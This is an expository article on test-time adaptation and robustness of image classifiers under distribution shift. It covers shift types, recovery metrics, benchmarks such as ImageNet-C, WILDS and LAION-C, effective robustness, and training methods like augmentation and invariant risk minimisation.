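# Test-time adaptation and robustness of vision models under distribution shift

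## Distribution shift and the ways a model can respond

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as cat or dog, or healthy tissue or tumour. Engineers train it on labelled images and then run it on new ones without changing its weights. This works well when the new images resemble the training images, but often they do not. Accuracy drops when, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner or fog settles over a road. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of images and labels in training and the distribution in use.

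One broad remedy for distribution shift is to build a model that tolerates it with fixed weights, for instance by training on more varied images. The other is *test-time adaptation* (TTA), which alters a trained model, or its predictions, using the unlabelled images that arrive after deployment. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, trace the current wave of this research to around 2020 and review more than 400 papers. Most such papers report how much accuracy a method recovers, but it is harder to establish why. The same gain can come from something the model learned about the new images, a correction it recomputes every time, or robustness it had before adaptation began.

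### Kinds of shift

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over images $x$ and their correct labels $y$. Training examples come from the *source distribution* $p_S(x,y)$, and the model trained on them is the *source model*. After deployment, examples come from the *target distribution* $p_T(x,y)$, but the model receives only the unlabelled images, called the *target data*.

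There are two ways to factor the joint distribution of images and labels. One is the distribution of images, $p(x)$, times the probability of each label given the image, $p(y\mid x)$. The other is the class frequencies, $p(y)$, times the distribution of images within each class, $p(x\mid y)$. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

In *covariate shift* the images change but the correct label for a given image does not:

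$$p_S(x) \neq p_T(x), \qquad p_S(y\mid x) = p_T(y\mid x).$$

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving model trained on clear-weather images that then has to work in fog or snow. Most TTA research addresses this kind of shift, where a car looks different but should still be labeled a car.

In *label shift* the classes become more or less frequent while each class looks the same as before:

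$$p_S(y) \neq p_T(y), \qquad p_S(x\mid y) = p_T(x\mid y).$$

Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans, and a clinic uses it for screening in a region where the disease is common. Diseased scans look the same as in the training data ($S$), but they make up a larger share of the clinic's scans ($T$). By Bayes' rule, this changes the best guess for an ambiguous scan, because $p_T(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p_S(y\mid x)\,p_T(y)/p_S(y)$.

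*Concept shift* leaves the images alone and changes what counts as the right answer:

$$p_S(x) = p_T(x), \qquad p_S(y\mid x) \neq p_T(y\mid x).$$

Xiao and Snoek mention different annotation methods as one cause of concept shift. Two clinics might photograph the same kinds of mole, but one might label some moles suspicious that the other would label benign. No method that uses only unlabelled images can adapt to pure concept shift, because the target images are statistically identical to the source images.

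Covariate shift and label shift both change $p(x)$, but the changes can look alike. A batch of unusually bright photographs might be due to haze (covariate shift) or to more white objects (label shift), and the right response differs. The two shifts often occur together in real deployments, as Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

### What the network computes

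A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *features*. Features in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and those in later layers to patterns closer to parts of objects. The final list, $z$, is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where images of the same class ideally lie close together. Fog or noise moves images to regions of this space that contain few or no training images.

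The last layer turns $z$ into one score per class, the *logit* $s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ are learned in training. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. With two classes and a single feature, this reduces to a threshold on that feature.

*Softmax* converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

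Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People read these as the model's confidence in each class, but predictions with a score of 0.67 aren't guaranteed to be right 67% of the time, especially under distribution shift.

*Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

In the example, the entropy is 0.83 using natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.10 when all three classes are equally likely. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 cuts the entropy to 0.44 without changing the predicted class. A low-entropy prediction is confident but may still be wrong. Many TTA methods nevertheless try to reduce entropy because they can compute it without labels.

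A *gradient step* is the basic move by which a network learns. Given a loss $L$, a number that is small when the outputs are as desired, the step changes the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In ordinary training $L$ compares predictions with correct labels. At test time there are none, so a method needs a substitute, such as entropy or agreement with a *pseudo-label*, which is the model's own prediction treated as if it were true.

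CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed last layer. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption receive similar feature vectors. To classify images, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a gull", and the text network turns it into a vector $t_c$. The logit is the cosine similarity between the image vector and $t_c$, multiplied by a constant, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities as before. An adaptation method can therefore change the texts as well as the image network. The best choice seems to depend on the shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that methods which update normalisation layers, the layers that rescale features, do much better on synthetic corruptions than on natural shifts. Many methods that rank highest on natural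 shifts rank only in the middle on corruptions.

### What data each approach may use

| Setting | Data before deployment | Data during use | Model during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled images from several source domains | None | Fixed |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source images together with unlabelled target images | None | Fixed |
| Source-free adaptation | Labelled source images first; later the source model and the whole unlabelled target set, over many passes | None | Fixed after adaptation |
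| Test-time training | Labelled source images, plus a second task that needs no labels | Target images as they arrive | Changes, then resets or carries on |
| Fully test-time, episodic | Whatever produced the source model | The current image or batch | Resets each time |
| Fully test-time, online | Whatever produced the source model | Each batch once, in order | Carries its state forward |
| Fully test-time, continual | Whatever produced the source model | Each batch once, from a series of unannounced shifts | Carries its state forward without resets |

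The terminology is not quite standard. Liang and colleagues count source-free adaptation as a kind of TTA, while Xiao and Snoek treat it as a related but separate problem because it needs the whole target set in advance.

Domain generalisation is the most demanding approach during training, because the developer has to prepare for shifts without any sample of them. Robustness to one kind of shift often does not transfer to another, according to *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), and the usual practice is to widen the training data in the hope that it will contain the test distribution. Unsupervised domain adaptation is easier because the developer already has images from the target, but the resulting model suits only that target.

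Test-time training prepares a model to adapt without knowing the target distribution in advance. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network both to classify objects and to predict which multiple of 90 degrees an image had been rotated by. The rotation task needs no human labels, so the network can train on a rotated test image before classifying the original. The standard version takes ten gradient steps on each image and then discards the updates, while the online version takes one step per image and keeps them. Fully test-time adaptation drops the second task and can start from any trained model whose internals are accessible.

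Access to source data sometimes helps adaptation a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested a hard shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, on which the source model had an error of 71.3%. Tent, their fully test-time method of minimising entropy, raised the error to 79.8%, while a domain adaptation method that trained on source and target images together reduced it to 38.7%. The method in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) also uses both sets, but it failed to improve on its unadapted model for the same pair of datasets.

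Sun and colleagues found that online test-time training had lower error on 13 of 15 corruptions than a domain adaptation method, even though the latter had the entire unlabelled test set during training. They argue that domain adaptation has to find features that work for both distributions, whereas an online method can forget the source. This is plausible for a long run of one corruption, but forgetting the source could reduce accuracy if the original images return. The theoretical results that Niu and colleagues review do not settle which method to choose, because they hold only for particular objectives, update rules and streams.

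### Where recovered accuracy comes from

The settings describe access to data, while the following three working definitions describe what produces the accuracy. *Tolerance* is accuracy that a fixed model keeps under shift without using target data. *Compensation* is a correction that the system recomputes from the current batch or image and then discards. *Learned adjustment* is a stored change, made from target data, that improves accuracy on target images not used to make it.

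Other authors classify these methods differently. Niu and colleagues count both episodic and continual methods as "test-time learning", provided that feedback from test data changes some state that the system then uses. Maharana and colleagues call continual adaptation "purely corrective", although it stores its changes. The distinction between compensation and learned adjustment matters because the two lead to different predictions about the next image.

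To measure how much came back, one needs the *frozen baseline*, which is the source model run on target data with nothing changed. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses this reference and gives every method the same target batches. The *recovered share* is then

$$R = \frac{A_T^{\text{adapted}} - A_T^{\text{frozen}}}{A_S^{\text{frozen}} - A_T^{\text{frozen}}},$$

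where $A_S^{\text{frozen}}$ is the source model's accuracy on unshifted test images and the other two terms are accuracies on target images. Zero means no gain, one means full recovery, and a negative value means that adaptation did harm.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the same measure "recovery rate" in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*. Their method recovered on average 36.4% of the loss in trajectory error but only 9.3% of the loss in a composite driving score, so a recovery rate means little unless the metric is also given. They average only over models that the corruption harmed, because for the others the denominator is zero or negative.

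Older papers on domain adaptation often report a similar-looking percentage with a different denominator, which is not comparable with a recovered share. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, for example, reports that a rise in accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% on house numbers covers 79.7% of the gap between 86.7% and the 92.2% reached by a model trained on labelled target images. Neither kind of percentage measures how long recovery took. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this separately, as the time a method needs after a shift before its excess error stays below a chosen level with high probability.

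As a toy example, suppose a classifier has to tell ravens from gulls by brightness alone, and the two birds are equally common. Brightness is normally distributed with mean 0 for ravens and mean 4 for gulls, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. The best threshold is 2, which lies two standard deviations from each mean, so accuracy is $\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

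Now haze adds 2 to the brightness of every image. Ravens average 2, right on the threshold, and half of them pass for gulls. Gulls average 6 and nearly all stay correct. Accuracy falls to about 75%. Moving the threshold to 4 restores 97.7%, and the recovered share is

$$R = \frac{97.7 - 75.0}{97.7 - 75.0} = 100\%.$$

This is covariate shift because each bird is still the same species. But the feature's meaning has changed, since a brightness of 3 used to indicate a gull and now indicates a raven.

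The classifier can find the new threshold without labels, because the average brightness of a large hazy batch is also 4. The regained 22.7 points are compensation if the classifier recomputes that average for each batch and then discards it, and learned adjustment if it stores the 4 and uses it on other hazy images. Both methods score 97.7% on large hazy batches, but only the stored value works for a single hazy image, because the threshold can't be determined from one image's brightness. When the haze lifts, the stored threshold misclassifies half the gulls and accuracy falls to 75%, while the average of a new batch returns to 2.

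Batch averages are also vulnerable to label shift. If there is no haze but nine in ten birds are ravens, the average drops to 0.4. A threshold there gives 69% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the original threshold. The best threshold rises to about 2.5, because an ambiguous bird is now more likely to be a raven.

Suppose instead that the classifier uses bill shape, a feature that haze does not affect, with means 0 and 3, standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 1.5. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1.5) = 93.3\%$ before and after the haze, with no target data at all. That is tolerance. Against its own frozen baseline its recovered share is undefined, since nothing was lost and nothing gained. Against the frozen *brightness* classifier, however, the formula gives

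$$\frac{93.3 - 75.0}{97.7 - 75.0} = 81\%.$$

A careless comparison would report this as recovery, so the adapted model and the frozen baseline have to be the same source model.

The same confusion can arise whenever a method changes both training and test-time behaviour. Sun and colleagues controlled for this with a network that learned the rotation task in training but stayed fixed at test time. On video frames from seven object classes, a plain classifier reached 41.4% and the fixed control 42.4%, so tolerance accounts for one point. Standard test-time training, which discards its update after each image, reached 45.2%, and the 2.8 points it gained over the control are compensation. Keeping the updates raised accuracy to 45.4%, but the extra 0.2 points come from the dog class alone. Even they are not clear evidence of learned adjustment, because the online version also updates on each frame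 before classifying it.

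## Robustness benchmarks and what their scores mean

The accuracies used to calculate a recovered share come from a fairly small group of public test sets, most of them derived from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In a typical experiment, the source model is trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Its accuracy on ImageNet's own test images is the unshifted accuracy, and the target data is a corrupted or newly collected set of images. What a gain means depends on how the target images differ from the training images, which is less obvious than it used to be.

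### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test of synthetic corruption. The test applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each, which gives 75 altered copies of the set. The corruptions include three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Some corruptions vary even at a fixed severity. For example, each image gets a new fog pattern.

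ImageNet-C changes the images but keeps their correct labels and the class frequencies the same, so it tests covariate shift without label shift. This favours methods that rely on batch averages, which can be misleading under label shift.

The official score starts from $\bar E_c(f)$, the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. Some corruptions hide the object more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

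$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar E_c(f)}{\bar E_c(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many adaptation papers use as their source model, scored 76.7. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scored 104.4, although its error on clean images was slightly lower than AlexNet's.

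A low mCE can simply reflect a better classifier. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so it had a large lead before any corruption. *Relative* corruption error first subtracts each network's clean error from its average. Suppose that on some corruption AlexNet averages 80% error and ResNet-50 averages 60%. The corruption error is $60/80 = 75\%$, which looks like progress, but the relative version is

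$$\frac{60 - 23.9}{80 - 43.5} = 99\%.$$

The corruption costs both networks about 36 points. On this relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement between AlexNet and the ResNets.

They also discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to estimate performance on corruptions a model has never seen. Earlier work had found that a network fine-tuned on one type of blur did not become robust to others. Test-time adaptation is hard to reconcile with this rule, because an online method updates itself on thousands of unlabelled images with the same corruption. By the end of the run the corruption is no longer new to it, so its score measures something different from a fixed model's score on the same images.

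Adaptation papers also usually report plain error at severity 5, the strongest level, without dividing it by AlexNet's error. Plain error is necessary for calculating a recovered share, but it can't be compared with an mCE.

### Natural shifts

Other test sets use unaltered images and obtain the shift from how someone chose or collected them.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet's test images |
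|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by closely following the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches of the same classes |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs from 200 classes, kept only if a ResNet-50 misclassified them |

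In theory, ImageNet-V2 should have the same distribution as the original ImageNet test set, but models score lower on it, while people do about equally well on both. ImageNet-A is closer to a collection of one network's mistakes than to a sample from a new environment.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carries over little or not at all to natural ones. Most training techniques designed for robustness did not improve robustness to the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though some models trained on 100 times more images gained nothing. A method that recovers accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore needs separate evidence that it works on natural shifts.

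*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) contains ten datasets with distribution shifts that specialists had met in their own work. Six of the datasets consist of images, each labelled with a domain such as its hospital or camera. In some datasets the test domains are entirely new, while in others they also appear in training and the score is the model's performance on the group where it does worst.

| Dataset | Task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Shifted |
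|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Species in camera-trap photographs | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic perturbation in cell images | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in field photographs | Place and time | Average accuracy per domain | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
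| PovertyMap | Wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Worst correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Macro F1 scores each species on both missed animals and false alarms, then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. These figures are for standard networks of the time, mostly ResNets and DenseNets. They show how much accuracy those networks lost under the shifts and don't indicate how well current models perform.

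The in-distribution column is hard to define because the shifted images may be harder in themselves, as well as unfamiliar. If a network trained to find wheat heads in European fields does worse in North America, some of the drop may come from unfamiliar conditions. But if the wheat also grows more densely there, the task would be harder even for a network trained on local images. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to train a second model on a mixture of both distributions and test it on the shifted images, as they did for RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, the table instead compares held-out images from the training domains with images from new ones.

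The same problem affects the recovered share, whose denominator is the difference between source and target accuracy. If the target images are intrinsically harder, even perfect adaptation will not bring the share to 100%.

WILDS includes only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues left out several real shifts that didn't, including one across locations in street scenes for autonomous driving, so the gaps in the table are larger than a randomly chosen natural shift would produce. WILDS scores can also be very noisy. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation between training runs was 6.4 points, more than many published gains. An adaptation study can avoid most of this noise by comparing the adapted and frozen versions of the same trained network.

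### Effective robustness

If one fixed model is more accurate than another under distribution shift, it may just be more accurate in general. Relative corruption error tries to address this problem. Taori and colleagues address it by predicting a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy and measuring the difference between the actual and predicted values.

The prediction works because standard ImageNet models follow a strikingly regular pattern. If each model is a point, with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical, the points fall close to a straight line once both axes use the transformation

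$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The logit of a model's overall accuracy $a$ is the logarithm of the odds $a/(1-a)$, the number of right answers per wrong one. A network's class scores are also called logits, but they are a different quantity. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so equal gains become harder near the top, and the logit stretches that end of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and raises the logit far more than going from 50% to 51%.

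For ordinary accuracy $a_1$ and shifted accuracy $a_2$, the fitted line predicts

$$\hat a_2 = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(a_1) + \beta_0\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

*Effective robustness* is the model's height above the line, converted back to percentage points: $\rho = a_2 - \hat a_2$.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted this line to the average accuracy on the five natural-shift sets in the first table. They obtained a slope $\beta_1$ of 0.76 and an intercept $\beta_0$ of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99. For a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the calculation is

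$$\operatorname{logit}(0.76) = \ln\frac{0.76}{0.24} = 1.153,$$

$$0.76 \times 1.153 - 1.49 = -0.614,$$

$$\hat a_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.614}} = 0.351.$$

An ordinary model with 76% on ImageNet should thus get about 35% of the shifted images right. (The slope and the accuracy are both 0.76 by coincidence.)

Crabbé and colleagues also report accuracies for several models built on the same ResNet-50 design, which give the following results when put through the formula:

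| ResNet-50 model | ImageNet | Shifted average | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 30% | 30.0% | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, classifying from class names | 60% | 44% | 23.5% | 20.5 |
| The same CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76% | 43% | 35.1% | 7.9 |

The first model lies exactly on the line. CLIP lies far above it, and fine-tuning removes more than half of that gap. But fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted images by only one point. Most of the fall in effective robustness comes from the 16-point gain on ImageNet, which raises the accuracy that the line predicts on shifted images.

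Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist *adversarial examples*, which are images with tiny changes calculated to fool a classifier. On one set of video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is accuracy on shifted data with an intervention minus accuracy on the same data without it. For test-time adaptation, this is the gain over the frozen baseline, the numerator of the recovered share.

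Shifted accuracy doesn't always follow the line. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy because the test set was built from images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker models fail on nearly all of these images, while stronger models improve quickly. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) note in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the linear pattern also fails for some corruptions and some natural shifts, and that ordinary and shifted accuracy occasionally move in opposite directions. In such cases, a model's height above the line has no clear meaning.

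### CLIP and the choice of reference set

CLIP's 20-point lead in the table depends on using ImageNet accuracy as the reference, although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues examined this by training one group of models on ImageNet and another, in the style of CLIP, on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned pictures. They then tested both groups on ImageNet-V2 as the shifted dataset. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly scored higher on ImageNet-V2 than the ImageNet models did. The ImageNet models mostly scored higher when the reference was instead accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures.

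Each group of models looks robust when the reference set matches the other group's training data. A model tends to score lower on a reference set from an unfamiliar source, so the line predicts low accuracy on the shifted data, which the model easily exceeds.

Their remedy is to predict from both reference accuracies, $x$ and $y$, which replaces the line with a plane:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat a_2) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b.$$

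They repeated the comparison with models trained on 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. With ImageNet as the only reference, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points over four natural-shift sets. With both references, the average was −0.00. The fit also improved, and on ImageNet-R the share of variation it explained rose from 22% to 98%.

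Adding a variable cannot worsen a fit on the data used to make it, so a test on models left out of the fit is more convincing. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, which were left out, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 when the variable was added, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

The results suggest that these models' accuracy on the shifted sets is about what their accuracy on web images would predict, with no additional ability to cope with change. CLIP's accuracy on sketches and paintings is still useful to anyone who has to classify them. The method requires knowing the training data, so it can't settle the question for OpenAI's original CLIP, whose data are private. It may also overcorrect, because if the web collection already contains many drawings, accuracy on held-out web images partly measures accuracy on drawings.

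For test-time adaptation, ImageNet accuracy is a poor stand-in for CLIP's accuracy on unshifted data. Crabbé and colleagues report that the largest OpenAI CLIP they tested scored 75% on ImageNet and 72% on the shifted sets. A method that added 1.5 points on the shifted sets would recover 50% of the gap, but we can infer little from that three-point gap about how much accuracy the model lost to any shift.

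### LAION-C

Corruption benchmarks have the same problem with web-scale training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, though the search did not measure how common such pictures are. ImageNet-C was a fair test of unfamiliar input for networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a web-trained model's training data probably includes most of these corruptions.

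Li and colleagues then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They applied these at five intensities to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, for about 131,000 images in total. They tested 58 vision models, along with the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran a laboratory experiment with 19 people. In each of the experiment's 11,400 trials, a person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to pick a class. The best-model column below gives the highest score among the 18 models the paper lists results for.

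| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 coloured shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
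| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other images | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. Overall, the top model averaged 67.5% and the best human scored 55.2%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The models' lead comes almost entirely from the three distortions in the lower half of the table. The best person was still ahead on Mosaic, and people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

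The comparison also somewhat favours the models. Each participant completed ten blocks, five per distortion, which implies that the best person on a given distortion was the best of about six people, compared with dozens of models. Models may also be recognising different things from people. Stickers hide about 92% of the object at the top intensity, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the parts of the background still visible. This counts as tolerance by the definition used here, but it would probably fail on objects in unusual surroundings.

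### Does "hard" mean "out of distribution"?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The first is the search for similar pictures. Another is a distance score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a network's features on two sets of images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

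Using CLIP features, the LAION-C paper reports a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Some of the 40 presumably reflects ordinary differences between ImageNet photographs and web pictures. The ordering supports the paper's claim that LAION-C is further out of distribution for models trained on LAION, although the distances depend on which network supplies the features.

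Li and colleagues' remaining argument, that LAION-C is harder for models, is much weaker. They picked the distortions partly because current models already handled simpler ones well. They then tuned the top intensity until either people or a standard vision model performed at chance. Low accuracy at that level results from this design choice, so it can't be evidence that the images are unfamiliar.

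An image can be hard because it is unlike anything in training, or because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to classify it. A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper helps to separate the two. Li and colleagues trained a large web-scale model on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the six distortions applied. At the top intensity of Vertical Lines, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so nearly all the difficulty came from lack of practice. On Mosaic it rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%. Better training might add more, but much of the information has probably gone. (For Stickers and Geometric Shapes, the paper's averages disagree with its results by intensity, so they are less useful here.)

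The distinction matters for adaptation because updating the model cannot restore information the image has lost. At the highest intensity, an adaptation method could gain up to 70 points on Vertical Lines and perhaps half that on Mosaic.

High accuracy on a distortion also doesn't mean that the model has seen it before. The Luminance Checkerboard is as artificial as the other distortions, yet one model classified 98.6% of those images correctly. A high ImageNet-C score could therefore come from either prior exposure to the corruptions or real tolerance of them.

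Current multimodal models provide further examples of difficulty without an obvious shift. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on elementary questions, many about images. Models had some of their lowest accuracy on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. People struggled most with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Some models find it hard to count how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them, but this is very unlikely to be because their training data lacks mugs.

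### Consistency across small changes

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's predictions are stable. Hendrycks and Dietterich released a second test set, ImageNet-P, to measure this. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly at each step, for instance by tilting or growing brighter. The score is based on how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next, whether or not either prediction is correct.

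Kelly and colleagues applied a stricter version of this idea to current models. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or visual layout. They sampled six answers to each question and estimated the probability that four answers to each question in a family, 16 in total, would all be correct. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

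Visual perception errors, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Additional reasoning at test time did little to help on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

These results come from questions chosen because at least one earlier model had failed them, so they overstate how often models err in everyday use. The variants also don't represent a shift from any known training distribution. However, the results show that failures can be limited to one variant of a question. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four variants, and different companies' models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning,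 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely missed the other three.

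## Training a fixed model to tolerate shift

The simplest way to prepare a model for unfamiliar domains is to pool the labelled images from all available domains and train on them together. This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), or plain training. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

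In the toy raven and gull example, a brightness classifier trained on equal numbers of clear and hazy images would put its threshold at 3, halfway between the best values for the two kinds of weather. It would score 92.0% in both, whereas the classifier trained only on clear images scored 97.7% in clear weather and 75% in haze. But if thicker haze added 4 to the brightness instead of 2, ravens would average 4, which is above the threshold, and overall accuracy would fall to 58%.

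Researchers have tried to improve on plain training by changing the training images, the loss, the final weights or the pretraining data. These methods all produce a fixed model, so any accuracy they add under shift comes from tolerating the shift rather than adapting to it at test time.

### Augmentation

*Augmentation* means training on altered copies of the images while keeping their labels. AugMix, a widely used method, sends an image $x$ through several short chains of simple operations $c_1,\dots,c_k$, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours. It then blends the results with the original, using random weights $w_i$ that sum to one and a random $m$ between 0 and 1:

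$$\tilde x = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,c_i(x).$$

The loss also rewards consistent predictions for the original and two such copies:

$$\ell\big(p(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x),\,p(\tilde x_1),\,p(\tilde x_2)\big),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far the three predicted distributions are from their average. DeepAugment makes stranger copies. It passes each image through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, after randomly distorting that network's internals, and trains on the output with the ordinary loss.

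Both methods assume that unseen domains differ from the training images in roughly the way the altered copies do, and that the alterations do not change the correct label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes augmentation as feature removal, because it makes predictions less dependent on whatever it varies. This hurts accuracy when the label depends on the removed feature. A digit classifier trained to ignore 180-degree rotations, for example, would confuse 6 and 9. The first assumption often fails too, since most of the robustness training that Taori and colleagues tested did not help on natural shifts.

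### Invariance and worst-case objectives

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features $\Phi$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every training domain at once. If $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_d(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } d.$$

Brightness fails this condition because its best threshold is 2 in clear weather and 4 in haze. Bill shape meets it because its best threshold is 1.5 in both. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so practical versions replace it with a penalty of adjustable strength.

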